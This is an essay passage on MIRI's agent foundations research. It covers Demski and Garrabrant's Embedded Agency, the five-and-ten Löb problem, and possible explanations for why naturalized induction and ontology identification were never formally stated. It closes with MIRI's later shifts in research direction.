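In 2018 and 2019 Abram Demski and Garrabrant, both at MIRI, reorganized the 2014 problems around a single question. *Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, a Cartesian agent playing a video game, with Emmy, an embedded agent. Alexei can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world and can alter her own parts. Demski and Garrabrant feel that AIXI explains how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

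Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four topics: how Emmy makes decisions, how she models the world, how she builds successors she can trust, and how she keeps her own parts from working against her. Naturalized induction and ontological crises belong to the second, along with logical uncertainty and the grain of truth problem. But they stress that all four topics are aspects of the same problem.

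Their discussion of a world too large for Emmy to model suggests one connection. A Bayesian agent doesn't need a true hypothesis to predict fairly well. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the agent's total logarithmic score is at most 10 bits worse than that hypothesis's, whatever the world is like. Without a true hypothesis, though, the agent may keep switching between hypotheses forever, and may be badly wrong about things it doesn't observe directly, which are often the things its goals are about. An agent too small for its world might therefore predict what its camera will show and still be wrong about how much diamond there is.

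*Embedded Agency* uses a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill to show that self-knowledge can also interfere with decisions. The agent wants as much money as possible and knows its own source code. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

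Given enough time, the agent would find any proof of the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", and would then take the $5. The first half of the sentence would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the sentence would make it true, and the agent's axioms can prove this. By Löb's theorem, they can then prove the sentence itself, so the agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

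Naturalized induction aimed partly to give an agent an accurate model of itself. The example suggests that doing so could make another problem on the agenda harder, so researchers may not be able to solve the problems one at a time. Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that Bensinger gave naturalized induction the right structure. They write that a separate hypothesis connecting experience to physics is "certainly not how we imagine babies learning".

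*Embedded Agency* ends by explaining the motive for this research. It describes the work as largely a reorganization of the 2014 agenda, but presents it as an intellectual puzzle and not as a strategy for making AI safe. The concern is that the basic concepts people use for agents don't fit agents inside the world, and that developers would be in a bad position if they built powerful systems while still relying on those concepts. The paper does not predict that a future system will cause a disaster because it models the world badly. It compares this work to science and most other alignment research to engineering.

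Demski and Garrabrant believe that curiosity has practical advantages, because it leads researchers to recheck assumptions they might otherwise rely on. Aiming to become less confused also lets researchers make progress on a problem without the set of environments, score and prior that the 2014 agenda called for, but it makes that progress harder to show to others.

### Explanations for the missing statements

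In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that naturalized induction could not yet be stated formally because it depended on a theory of logical uncertainty. One of the advisors who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 suggested a similar connection for ontology identification. People reason about atoms even if atoms aren't the basic components of reality, and the advisor thought this might involve a form of logical uncertainty. Soares largely agreed, and expected that tools for logical uncertainty would also help model reasoning with high-level concepts.

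Logical induction arrived in September 2016, but no agreed statement of either problem followed, which is a difficulty for this explanation. The problems may also depend on decision theory, as the choice between the two bills suggests, but that mainly explains why a complete agent is hard to design. Soares asked which worlds contain a given algorithm without mentioning decisions, and that question stayed open too.

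Another explanation is that nobody could say what conditions a right answer must satisfy. Soares wrote in 2015 that success was much harder to define for an embedded agent, and Garrabrant and colleagues described the same gap in earlier work on logical uncertainty. The inference that this is the main reason both problems still lack a formal statement fits the record well. For example, MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, an undated overview, describes de Blanc's work as a solution for a limited class of models, though he had no criterion for a correct translation.

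Logical uncertainty also had no criterion in 2014, and researchers found one two years later. Garrabrant and colleagues could judge a reasoner by whether traders make money from it, because a proof can eventually settle a bet about a mathematical claim. No later event settles whether an agent was right to transfer its goal from carbon atoms to nuclei with six protons, so researchers can't simply copy this criterion for ontology identification. They might still find one of another kind.

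In an email that Soares reprints, Yudkowsky wrote that most of the benefit comes from "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open". That is a lower standard than stating a problem so that people know when somebody has solved it. Both problems met the lower standard quite well, since researchers outside MIRI recognized them and worked on them for years.

It is also possible that too few people worked on the problems. Dewey raised this possibility for axiomatic descriptions of AI in general, and applying it to these two problems is again an inference. MIRI was small, with a budget of about $2 million in 2016. Soares told Open Philanthropy that $3 million to $4 million would pay for nine core researchers. MIRI also chose topics partly because few others worked on them.

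Against this, a small team produced logical induction, while ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge drew many proposals but no solution. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the work on logical uncertainty could draw on decades of earlier work by logicians, and a contest entry is not equivalent to years of research. Still, the contest makes it less likely that ontology identification remained unsolved only because too few capable people had worked on it.

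The most basic objection, which Richard Ngo made in his 2018 essay *Realism about rationality*, is that ideal rationality may have no exact theory. The title refers to a mindset that includes the belief that some simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general. Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Physicists can define momentum exactly, but fitness, though a useful concept, becomes messy when biologists try to define it precisely. He didn't count AIXI as a counterexample, for the same reason that he wouldn't call physics a simple description of biology.

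Demski replied that he didn't believe in a true rationality or a true decision theory either. He worked on these questions because he was still confused about what words like "agency" and "intelligence" describe, and he thought safety work was fairly hopeless while that confusion lasted. This is a good defense of studying the questions, and it matches the end of *Embedded Agency*. It is a weaker defense of the 2014 request for a formal statement as good as Solomonoff's, because someone can become less confused about fitness without finding an exact definition of it.

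Ngo's objection doesn't explain everything, since logical induction is an exact theory of at least one part of good reasoning. The objection is stronger against ontology identification. People's goals come from concepts that developed haphazardly, as Dai had pointed out, so the translation of those goals might be inexact even with a perfect theory of prediction.

### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI moved away from its published agenda in stages. In November 2018 it announced that it had been pursuing new research directions and would keep most of its results private by default, though work on embedded agency continued in public. At the end of 2020 it reported that the research it had started in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in that research to make it MIRI's main effort.

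In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, and it wanted governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Its agent foundations team left later that year. MIRI changed its priorities because of the lack of time, not because it had concluded that the 2014 problems were meaningless. The 2016 reviewers had also raised the issue of time when they doubted that the work could help if deep learning advanced quickly.

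Other people now do most of this research. Wyeth, Hutter, and Meulemans and colleagues work on agents that predict themselves. Wentworth and Lorell work on natural latents, and Kosoy and others work on infra-Bayesianism.
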